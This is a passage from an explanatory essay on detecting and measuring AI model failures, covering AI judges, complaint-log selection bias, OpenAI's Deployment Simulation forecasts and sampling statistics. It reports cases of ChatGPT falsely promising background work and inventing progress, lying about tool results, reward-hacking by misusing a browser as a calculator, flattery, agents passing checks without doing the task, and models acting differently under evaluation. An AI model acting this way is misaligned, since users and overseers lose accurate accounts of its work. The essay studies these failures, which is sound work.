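|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 9 |
| 1% | 20 | 90 |
| 30% | 600 | 2,700 |

All three rows fit the published ratio, but the share of correct flags ranges from 0.2 to 60 per cent. The search would find the same 18 per cent of all violations in each row, because that figure depends only on the ratio and how often moods worsen.

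The judge's diagnosis should remove many false alarms, but the share of its reports that are correct also depends on how common violations are, as with any AI judge.

The ratio doesn't establish that the violations upset people, either. Longer conversations give the model more chances to break a rule and the user more time to get annoyed, so length might explain part of the association. A judge looking for something ChatGPT did to upset the user may also produce false positives.

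#### Which models make good judges

Sheahan compared OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 as judges on real conversations and on conversations in which testers had tried to provoke bad behavior. GPT-5 was best and o1 worst at matching human experts' severity scores and at finding real problems without raising false alarms. Giving a judge more reasoning time helped less than using a more capable model.

The second measure was the *F1 score*, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

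F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

A judge with a precision of 75 per cent and a recall of 60 per cent, for example, scores 0.67. The better judges scored higher mainly because they missed fewer problems. The test set deliberately contained more bad behavior than normal traffic, which makes it suitable for ranking judges but inflates their precision. The ranking is good news for developers because the best models of late 2026 are much more capable than GPT-5.

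### Two failures diagnosed

#### The promised background work

In one of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours and grew frustrated. ChatGPT contradicted its earlier reports of progress and eventually admitted it couldn't do the work.

The model failed in two ways. It had no tool for working between messages, which is a capability gap. A developer could close the gap by adding one, and many AI agents can now keep working while the user does something else. But the missing tool doesn't explain why the model made its promises. It could have told the user at the start, as it did at the end, that it couldn't work between messages.

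To check this, a developer could ask the model in many new conversations whether it can keep working after it replies. If it usually says no, it had the right information and made the promise anyway, which is misalignment even by a fairly strict standard. If it usually says yes, it was wrong about its own abilities, and the promise was probably a mistake. The late admission isn't enough to tell which happened, because models sometimes change their answers when a user gets annoyed.

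The reports of progress are harder to excuse, because even if the model was wrong about its abilities, it had no evidence that it had done any work. The best diagnosis is therefore both a capability gap and misalignment. Adding the tool would not by itself stop the model from inventing progress on the next task it couldn't do.

#### The destructive macro

Another user asked ChatGPT for an Excel *macro*, a small program that runs inside a spreadsheet, to delete certain data. The request didn't make clear whether to delete only some cells or the whole rows containing them. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking what the user meant or making a backup. The user ran it and replied, surprised and annoyed, that it had deleted all their data.

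The first barrier here was an unclear request. If the developer rewrites it to specify the cells and the model produces correct code, the model was able to write the macro. The developer can then test whether it could have noticed the danger by restoring the original wording and adding a general instruction to ask before writing code that deletes anything. If the model then asks about the rows, it was able to spot the ambiguity but didn't act on it. If it still doesn't ask, the developer can ask it directly whether the request has more than one meaning. A model that can't identify the second meaning even then has a capability gap in understanding requests.

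A capable model can easily spot this ambiguity, so this is most likely mild misalignment rather than a capability gap. OpenAI wanted the model to ask when appropriate, and Sheahan calls the case a minor violation of the Model Spec. By the stricter definition, it was more likely a mistake, because nothing suggests that the model knew the user wanted to keep the rest of each row. A rule that destructive code must first ask for confirmation or make a backup would protect the user in either case.

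### Grouping failures into themes

A developer with thousands of diagnosed failures needs to group similar ones. OpenAI's models cluster the judges' findings and summarise each group, much as Anthropic's tool Clio clusters conversations by what people use Claude for. Sheahan checked the results against known differences between models. The clusters showed that GPT-5 was less chatty than GPT-4o but made fewer false claims, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. These findings matched users' comments on social media and OpenAI's release notes. The check is reasonable, but it shows only that the method can recover differences people already knew about, which are likely to be the largest.

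Yu and colleagues built their themes by hand. Two researchers independently labelled a random fifth of the reports, combined their labels into a hierarchy, and tested it on new reports until they needed no new categories. They labelled what the user saw separately from what had caused it. This seems worth copying, because the same symptom can have several causes, and grouping reports by symptom alone would mix them. Of the 239 failures in which the program ran but behaved wrongly, 67 came from incompatible software, 63 from incorrect settings and 41 from faulty text processing.

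The Claude Code complaints had the same problem. Three separate changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like one general decline. Sorting the complaints by date, product version and whether the session had been left idle would have revealed more than sorting them by wording.

A developer can then run the tests on a few cases from each group instead of on every failure. Suppose the developer tests ten cases in which the model wrote a destructive macro. If the same change to the instructions makes the model ask a clarifying question in all ten, that change is probably right for the rest of the group. If it fixes only four, the failures in the group have more than one cause, and the group needs to be split.

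## Why a collection of failures does not give a failure rate

When a developer sorts a collection of failures into themes, the largest theme may not be the most common problem, because its size also depends on how the failures got into the collection. Suppose a model promises work it can't do in 50 of every 100,000 replies, and users complain about half of those replies. It also invents facts in 500 of every 100,000 replies, but users notice and complain about only 1 per cent of those. A collection built from complaints will hold 25 cases of false promises for every 5 of invented facts, so false promises will look five times as common as invented facts when they are actually a tenth as common.

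A collection of complaints is subject to *selection bias*, error that arises because some cases are more likely than others to enter the sample. Gathering more complaints won't remove this bias, just as gathering more clicks on search results doesn't remove the bias in click data. The collection also doesn't show how many replies the model gave in total, so the same 25 complaints could mean a serious problem or a negligible one.

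This matters little to a developer who only wants to find out what can go wrong. One genuine case is enough to show that a failure exists, and a biased search, such as reading the conversations in which users got upset, will usually find one sooner than a random search. Measuring how common a failure is, however, requires a sample in which every reply had a known chance of selection.

### Prompts that caused trouble before

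OpenAI tests new models on Challenging Prompts, which are real users' prompts that previously led a model to misbehave. These make a good stress test because they concentrate failures. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 5.7 per cent of the prompts about hate, or about six in every 100. In ordinary use, only 39 of every 100,000 replies contained hateful content, so a sample of 100 replies would almost certainly contain none.

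The scores are much less useful for forecasting, as figures from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, show:

| Change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Unsafe answers to Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |
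| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

The test showed the correct direction of change for hate but the wrong direction for violent wrongdoing. For non-violent wrongdoing, a perfect test score corresponded to only a slight improvement in real use. Neither model failed on any of the extremism prompts, even though extremist content became more than five times as common in real use.

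A collection of failures is misleading partly because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of failing on each of 100,000 prompts. It fails on about 1,000, which the developer keeps as a test. If the same model answers those prompts again, it will fail on only about ten, so it will seem to have improved although nothing about it has changed. Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the drop would be smaller, but any test that consists of past failures will make the next model look better than it is to some extent.

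The collection also contains only prompts that earlier models failed on, so it can't show whether a new model fails on prompts they handled well. Models often recognise artificial tests, which is another reason to use real prompts. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations, so a test can overstate a problem as well as hide it.

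### Simulating a release

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes an alternative called *Deployment Simulation*. It replays ordinary conversations with a model that the company hasn't released yet:

1. *Sample.* The developer picks user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one it keeps the *conversation prefix*, meaning the conversation up to and including that message, and removes everything later.
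2. *Regenerate.* The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. *Search.* An automated audit looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has recorded before.
4. *Estimate.* The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for the AI judge that will label each kind, and counts how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. *Check.* After the release, the same judge labels a sample of real replies from the new model, and the developer compares the rates with the forecast.

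For example, a user asks for a script to rename holiday photographs, gets one, and complains that the script used the wrong date. If the sample includes this complaint, the new model receives the request, the old model's script and the complaint, and has to write the correction. The judge labels only that correction. The new model might never have got the date wrong, and how the user would have responded to its reply is unknown. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns, but found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

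The method samples messages, so the rates are per reply and long conversations count for more. A failure that affects one reply in 1,000 will affect about 2 per cent of conversations with 20 replies.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from the release of GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were from the "Thinking" versions, and the researchers excluded several kinds of traffic, such as traffic from business accounts. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven involved unsafe content, and most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

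### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict if a failure would become more or less common. They could compare it with Challenging Prompts on nine categories of unsafe content across three model changes, 27 cases in all. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

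Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where the test found no failures and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation got nine out of ten right and Challenging Prompts got seven. In the 14 cases where rates changed less, the simulation got eight right and Challenging Prompts got nine, while guessing would get about seven. So the simulation seems good at predicting large changes, but it can't reliably predict the direction of small ones.

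Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Across all the releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would mean forecasting 15 or 6.7. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because some of these failures are hundreds of times as common as others and even a crude forecast will get them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

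To get a rate from Challenging Prompts, the researchers fitted a line for each category:

log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*

Here *x* is the share of unsafe answers on the test and *q* is the rate in real use. The lines were fragile because *α* and *β* were estimated from only three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies and the simulation predicted 12.0. The real rate was 11.4. The simulation did better than the line in six of the nine categories.

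#### Assuming that nothing changes

The simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, that each failure will be exactly as common in the new model as in the last one. Williams and colleagues compared the two using a score that measures how surprising the real result would be if the forecast were true. For a forecast rate *p* and *K* failures among *N* replies, it is:

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

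Lower scores are better. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A few common failures largely decided the result:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's rate | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
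| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly that lies about tools would triple, which the old rate could not have done. It also predicted that false claims of background work would fall, but it underestimated the drop. Its prediction for fabricated facts was far off. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better average, so the result is stronger evidence that the two methods are similarly accurate than that the simulation is worse.

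The simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. OpenAI emphasises the first group because large changes matter most for a release decision. That is reasonable, but using the old rate as a forecast assumes no change, so it is bound to do badly where the change was large. The developer also can't tell before the release which group a category will fall into.

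The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. They had not yet looked at the results, so they couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to them. After seeing the results, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison. They report all three versions, and the simulation doesn't beat the old rates by a statistically significant margin in any of them. Its advantage over Challenging Prompts is significant in the final version (*p* = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

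### Calculator hacking

The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do a sum for a user but behaves as though it had searched for information. OpenAI classes this as *reward hacking*, which means earning a good score in training without doing what the developer wanted. Users who get the right number have little reason to complain.

The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misbehavior in the study. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of that release and found that the audit would have exposed the behavior in advance. This is the study's only example of the audit catching something new, and the test was fairly easy because the behavior was common.

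For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because in 200,000 replies the forecast corresponds to about three cases and the real rate to about 70.

To locate the error, the researchers ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. This splits the forecast error into two parts:

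forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ second simulation) × (second simulation ÷ real rate)

The two simulations use the same model and software, so any difference between their results comes from the choice of conversations. The second simulation and real use share the same model and kind of conversations, so any difference there comes from the simulated environment. The two errors can cancel out. If the old conversations double a rate and the simulated environment halves it, the forecast will be right by accident.

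The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight (21 ÷ 2.5) in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. A behavior involving a browser would plausibly be sensitive to such differences.

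This is encouraging, because a company can repair its software more easily than it can predict what people will ask next year. But tools remain difficult to simulate, because their results depend on websites and files that keep changing. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the harm that the developer is trying to predict. OpenAI therefore used another model to simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees used its coding agent, Codex. A judge saw a real continuation of a session and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

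The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on which conversations are used. Using 100,000 older, public WildChat conversations instead raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, so using only the most recent conversations might improve the forecasts. However, OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

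A forecast can also match the measured rate when both are wrong, because the same judge produces both. If false alarms make the judge report 18 cases per 100,000 replies when there are only 10, it will do so before and after the release, and the forecast will look accurate. For rare failures, people need to read the flagged replies before anyone relies on the rate.

### How many replies it takes

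Even a perfect judge can miss a rare failure if the sample is too small. If a failure has probability *p* in each reply, the chance that *n* randomly chosen replies contain no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A developer who reads 1,000 replies and finds no failures can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below three in 1,000, which is the 95 per cent upper bound.

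For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies, the numbers are:

| Replies in the sample | Expected cases | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

If a failure occurs in one in 100,000 replies, a developer who samples 100,000 replies will see no cases more than a third of the time. The developer would need to sample about 300,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

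Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes far more replies than finding examples of it. If a million replies contain ten cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 100,000. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent takes about 100 cases, which means about ten million replies. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new model has doubled the rate, a developer needs roughly 2.4 million replies from each model.

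Even rare failures are worth worrying about. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* points out that people query models billions of times a day. At one billion replies a day, a failure rate of one in 100,000 means 10,000 failures daily.

OpenAI puts the lower limit of its simulation at about one failure in 200,000 messages. By the same arithmetic, more than a third of samples of 200,000 would contain no examples of a failure that occurs at exactly that rate. Discovering a new kind of failure is harder still, because a single case may not be enough to reveal a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, their 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out a new failure only if it occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000. The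 3 ÷ *n* rule would have given one in 233,000. A new failure that occurred in one reply in 100,000 would produce about seven cases in a sample of that size, and would have only a 17 per cent chance of producing the ten needed for detection.

#### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

To avoid generating millions of replies, Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model with a version of itself that has had less safety training. Blends closer to the less safe version fail often enough to measure with fewer replies, and the researchers extrapolate from those failure rates to the original model's. In a test on a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, they needed about a thirtieth as many replies as ordinary sampling.

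Measuring a failure rate in real use still requires a random sample of conversations, even with methods that estimate how likely a model is to fail on particular prompts. If a model fails once in a million attempts at a certain request, its failure rate in real use still depends on how often people make that request, which a collection of dangerous prompts doesn't show.

### Using a failure collection and a random sample together

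A developer can combine the two by dividing all replies into groups, taking a random sample from each, and weighting the results by the real size of the groups. Suppose a model writes ten million replies in a month, and an automatic filter flags 100,000 of them because the user complained or seemed upset. A team reads 2,000 replies from each group:

| | Replies in the month | Replies read | Failures found | Estimated failures in the month |
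|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 9,900,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 19,800 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 4,000 | 104 | 24,800 |

The estimated failure rate is 24,800 out of ten million, or about 0.25 per cent. The unweighted count of 104 out of 4,000 would give 2.6 per cent. A team that looked only at flagged replies would miss about four-fifths of the failures.

The estimate for the unflagged group depends on only four failures, so the true number could be from about 5,000 to 51,000. Even if the team had found none, the 3 ÷ *n* rule would allow for nearly 15,000, three times as many as in the flagged group. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible from 4,000 replies, the team should take about 95 per cent of them from the unflagged group. If it wants examples to study, it should read mostly flagged replies, because a flagged reply is 25 times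 as likely to contain a failure as an unflagged one.

For very rare failures, the result depends heavily on the filter. Suppose there are 100 serious failures among the ten million replies, a rate of one in 100,000, and the filter flags 80 of them. The team could expect to find 20 failures by reading 25,000 flagged replies, but would need to read two million randomly chosen replies to find as many. However, it couldn't confirm that the filter catches 80 per cent, because the other 20 failures are scattered among 9.9 million unflagged replies. It could conclude only that there are probably at least 80 or so failures, with no useful upper limit. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest sampling more conversations that are likely to go wrong when failures are rare, then correcting for the oversampling. They acknowledge that this won't help when a new feature creates failures that no old conversation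 would trigger.

Developers can also use the collection and the random sample to improve each other over time. When a complaint reveals a new kind of failure, the developer can write instructions for a judge and run it over an existing random sample to get a first estimate of the rate. The developer can then decide what to fix first by considering both the rate and the harm each case does, since a rare failure that endangers someone may matter more than a common one that wastes a minute. After the fix, the original complaints serve as a stress test for the known cases, and a fresh random sample shows whether the failure has become less common in ordinary use. OpenAI has kept both kinds of test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which covers Challenging Prompts and cases flagged by users, and separately includes forecasts from Deployment Simulation for the company's internal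 use of Codex.

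## People and questions missing from the logs

A random sample of logged replies can show how often a model fails in the conversations that reached the log. It leaves out people who never use the assistant, questions they never ask it, and conversations the company doesn't keep. Before a developer can find a failure, four things have to happen:

- *Use*: someone with the need uses the assistant.
- *Asking*: they ask it about that need.
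- *Keeping*: the company keeps the conversation, and the team that studies failures may read it.
- *Sign*: something in the conversation, such as a complaint or an error that an AI judge can recognise, reveals the failure.

The chance that the developer finds the failure is the product of the four:

P(found) = P(use) × P(asking) × P(keeping) × P(sign)

Each probability applies only to cases that got through the earlier steps, just as a library patron looking for a book reaches each barrier only after passing the ones before it. The chain starts from needs that the model would fail to meet if asked, rather than from bad answers, because someone who never asks hasn't received an answer.

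### Weighting by inverse probability

Suppose that in one month 10,000 people need a script to rename their photographs, and another 10,000 need to know whether their new tablets are keeping them awake. The assistant would give all of them a bad answer. With invented chances for each step, the developer finds ten times as many bad scripts as bad answers about tablets:

| | Script | Tablets |
|---|---|---|
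| Use | 80% | 50% |
| Asking | 50% | 40% |
| Keeping | 50% | 50% |
| Sign | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of being found | 10% | 1% |
| Failures found | 1,000 | 100 |
| Weight (1 ÷ chance) | 10 | 100 |
| Weighted estimate | 10,000 | 10,000 |

*Inverse probability weighting* corrects this by counting each failure found as 1/*p* failures, where *p* is its chance of being found. If *N* failures each have the same *p*, the developer finds about *Np* of them, and the weighted count is about *Np* × 1/*p* = *N*.

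The correction depends on accurate chances. If the true chance for tablets were 2 per cent, the developer would find 200 failures, still give each a weight of 100, and estimate 20,000, twice the true number. Very small chances make the estimate unreliable even when the developer knows them exactly. At a chance of one in 10,000, the developer would find one case on average, with a weight of 10,000, and more than a third of the time would find none and estimate zero.

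Weighting can't account for people who have no chance of entering the log. They leave no records to multiply, so the developer can't tell whether there were ten failures or ten million. The problem is worse when these people share a category with people who do enter the log. If 4,000 of the people with tablets speak a language the assistant handles so badly that they never use it, a developer who works out the chances from the other 6,000 will get an estimate of 6,000 and have no reason to doubt it.

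Weighting works best when researchers chose the sample themselves. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, an AI model labelled conversations in the public WildChat collection by whether they had completed the user's task, and two people checked a sample of the labels. The sample deliberately over-represented the rarer labels, and the two checkers agreed with the model on 52 and 39 per cent of it. After weighting each label by how common it really was, the researchers estimated agreement of 72 and 81 per cent.

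Weighting a sample assumes that the people in it resemble the missing people in the same category. NISO's *ACRL Releases Findings on the State of US Academic Libraries* (2026) describes a survey that relies on this assumption, with answers from roughly 1,400 libraries weighted to represent all US academic libraries. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, give a reason to doubt the assumption for AI conversations. They took pairs of public collections and selected conversations so that both had the same mix of topics, tasks, kinds of follow-up and lengths. A classifier given only the users' messages still identified which collection a conversation came from 75 to 83 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The matching lowered its accuracy by at most six points.

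Weighting one collection by topic and task won't make it match another. Some of the remaining differences may be stylistic and have no effect on failures. But when Suh and Chang trained simulated users on different collections, the measured performance of the assistants that talked to them varied substantially with the collection.

### People who do not use the assistant

Some people are missing from the logs because of language. For *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) sampled 54,841 people from 227 countries who used Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Copilot, between April and September 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the estimated share of the population who could speak it. African languages were almost absent. On a multilingual test, 15 models averaged 64.6 per cent in the languages of Europe and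 the Americas and 41.3 per cent in five African languages.

This doesn't prove that poor answers drove people away, and models have improved in many languages since 2024. The study also included only users with at least five conversations, so it leaves out anyone who tried Copilot in Swahili, got nonsense and gave up before a fifth conversation.

People who could use another language may choose English anyway. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) describes an experiment in Curaçao and Aruba, where multilingual students had two short conversations with a chatbot that opened in English. English dominated both, but when the subject changed from university life to local food and traditions, the share of messages in Papiamentu (spelled Papiamento in Aruba) and Spanish rose from 15 to 24 per cent. The rise was statistically significant with only one of the models tested. A developer who sees mostly English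 in the logs might conclude that these users don't need Papiamentu, when they may not have been talking about the subjects they discuss in it.

People who write less fluent English also seem to get worse answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real requests for writing help at different levels of fluency and gave the resulting 190,911 variants to 34 open models. The least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent. The models imitated weak vocabulary and organisation, though not spelling mistakes.

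If such users are also less likely to use the assistant, the log will understate their problems. Suppose a fifth of people write less fluently and get a bad answer 15 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for everyone else. If everyone used the assistant equally, the overall failure rate would be 7 per cent. If the less fluent group is half as likely to use it, the rate in the log falls only slightly, to about 6.1 per cent, but the number of failures from that group halves. The developer could easily give the group's problems lower priority as a result.

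At the other extreme, heavy users take up more of a log than their numbers warrant. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* compares WildChat with random samples of Copilot users. Even people who had used WildChat's chatbots on only a few days asked for quite different things from Copilot users who were equally inactive:

| Share of conversations, least active users | Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
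| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

WildChat as a whole most resembled Copilot's most active users. Those users also completed more of their tasks in Copilot, though perhaps only because their requests were more concrete. Counting conversations instead of people in a log therefore probably gives extra weight to the users the assistant serves best.

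### Questions that people do not ask

Librarians have long worried about patrons who need help but don't come to the desk. In the foreword to Bidwell's study, the library researcher Catherine Sheldrick Ross writes that patrons don't ask when staff look bored or unapproachable. That is plausible, but the study can't show how often it happens, because its participants were students who had to ask a question for an assignment.

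At the median member of the Association of Research Libraries (ARL), the number of reference questions fell from 129,089 in 1999 to 66,300 in 2005. By 2009 it was 55,416, according to ARL's later figures. The work declined less than these counts suggest, because each question counts as one regardless of difficulty, and ARL notes that the people who still ask often need more help. Many of the missing questions must have been easy ones that people had started answering online. Attendance at library classes also more than doubled between 1991 and 2009, so some people may have learned to manage without asking.

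According to the blog personanondata, questions per student at American academic libraries fell from 1.85 in 2014 to 1.18 in 2023, while visits per student fell from 8.2 to 4.8. Questions per visit therefore went from 0.23 to 0.25. Students who came in seem to have asked about as often as before, so most of the loss in questions was at the "use" step of the chain. If the figures include questions that students sent online, though, the later ratio is too high.

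Students may ask fewer questions at a library help desk and still have as many unmet needs. In *Decline of the reference interview*, Woods describes how the University of Huddersfield gradually stopped staffing its help desk with subject librarians and began to offer online appointments. Students like the appointments, but Woods suspects that those who book them already know what help they need. At the old desk, a simple question often led to a conversation that uncovered a misconception. When a librarian emails a student to ask what they meant, the student often doesn't reply, so any misconception stays hidden.

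#### Learning what not to ask

Users of AI models may stop asking for things after a bad experience. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) links refusals that students expected with less use of ChatGPT afterwards, though this doesn't prove that the refusals caused the drop. When ChatGPT refused to answer an interview question in its own voice, one student in the paper asked for advice on how to answer and got what they needed. Another student wanted to compare two pages of a colouring book, and ChatGPT replied that it couldn't see images. That student answered with an insult and left, and had little reason to try again when ChatGPT later became able to read images.

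Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users through about 140,000 sessions and found that their ways of wording requests settled within a handful of sessions. In the Copilot data, users attempted roughly 10 to 30 per cent fewer kinds of task in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. Neither result shows that failures were responsible. People may have found what the assistant was useful for. Less active WildChat users also tried more kinds of task over time, not fewer.

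If users learn to avoid requests that fail, the number of logged failures will fall even if the model hasn't improved. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a spreadsheet in January, all get a broken formula, and none asks again. February's log will contain no broken formulas from them, so a developer who tracks only the monthly failure count would think the fault had gone away. If the developer also tracked the number of spreadsheet requests, they might notice that those requests had stopped.

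Users may ask some of these questions again when a new model is released. Zhu and colleagues found that people who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their wording again. The weeks after a release may therefore be a good time to invite users to retry tasks that used to fail.

### Conversations that researchers cannot read

Even a company with hundreds of millions of users may study only part of its traffic. For their forecasts of ChatGPT's behavior, Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out:

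- *Temporary Chats*, a mode for conversations that users don't want in their history. These may well include more questions about health, money or relationships.
- *Business traffic*, from ChatGPT Enterprise and from the API, the interface through which other companies build products on the models.
- *Codex*, OpenAI's coding agent, and employees' own conversations.
- *Conversations with file attachments*, because of technical limits in the software that processed the data.

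Excluding conversations with attachments can hide a whole class of failure. The man with insomnia described earlier uploaded a photograph of his tablets' label, and the model wrongly replied that it couldn't read images. This study would have excluded his conversation and any others like it, however common the failure was. OpenAI could include such conversations by improving its software, but people who refused the use of their conversations are entitled to keep them out of the sample.

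Without information about the excluded traffic, we can only place the overall failure rate within a wide range. If a share *w* of conversations is in the study and a fraction *r* of those fail, the overall rate lies between *wr*, if none of the excluded conversations fail, and *wr* + (1 − *w*), if they all do. With 70 per cent of traffic in the study and a failure rate of 1 per cent, the range is 0.7 to 30.7 per cent. The upper limit is unrealistic, but narrowing the range requires evidence from outside the sample. Williams and colleagues say that their rates best represent the filtered traffic.

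Researchers who use public data also filter it themselves. Potts and Sudhof, who used AI judges and found that most failures in WildChat were invisible, kept only the 478,498 English conversations. They then removed conversations in which the model refused immediately, and others that were adversarial, explicit or too ambiguous to classify. There were sensible reasons for these filters, but they exclude more than half of the collection, many refusals, and some of the people who had the most trouble putting a need into words.

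Some public collections contain only conversations that users chose to publish. *ShareChat* (2025) acknowledges that people probably share the exchanges they consider appropriate or valuable. Over 70 per cent of its conversations are with ChatGPT and less than 1 per cent with Claude, and its compilers can't tell how much of this imbalance reflects real sharing habits.

### Failures that people meet but do not report

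Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, made a rare direct comparison between what people report and what they have experienced. They had a model search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for cases in which an agent had handled a task badly, and sorted the 6,623 reports it found into 23 kinds. They then recruited 73 experienced users, showed each of them realistic scenarios for five of the kinds, and asked whether anything similar had happened to them. Some of the results were:

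| Kind of failure | Participants who had experienced it | Share of Reddit reports |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding to the user against the evidence | 15 of 17 | 1.4% |
| Too much flattery or apology | 13 of 16 | 1.3% |
| Passing a check without doing the real task | 4 of 17 | 1.9% |
| Exposing private information | 1 of 14 | 2.5% |

Across all 23 kinds, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.03, or practically none. Exposed information produced nearly twice as many Reddit reports as flattery, although flattery had affected about 11 times as large a share of participants. At face value, exposed information was about 20 times as likely to be reported per person affected, a larger imbalance than in the invented example above. The exact figure means little, because it depends on a single person out of 14 and the participants weren't the people posting on Reddit.

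Asking people to recall failures worked no better. Before they saw any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 people described a specific failure of the types the researchers were studying. Their accounts covered 14 of the 23 types, and nobody mentioned flattery.

### Testing old public conversations against current use

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how inaccurate failure rates are when estimated from an unrepresentative sample. They used OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, in which a model writes the next reply in an existing conversation, but replaced recent private conversations with about 100,000 WildChat conversations that were two to three years old. Five OpenAI models wrote new replies, and an AI judge checked them for 19 kinds of misbehavior. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the rates with those in each model's real ChatGPT traffic.

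For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were on average within about a factor of three of the true rate. If the true rate were 30 per 100,000 replies, an error of that size would give an estimate of 10 or 90. Across all five models, 95 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of about 11. The old conversations also showed GPT-5.1 using its search tool as a calculator, at a rate similar to the real one.

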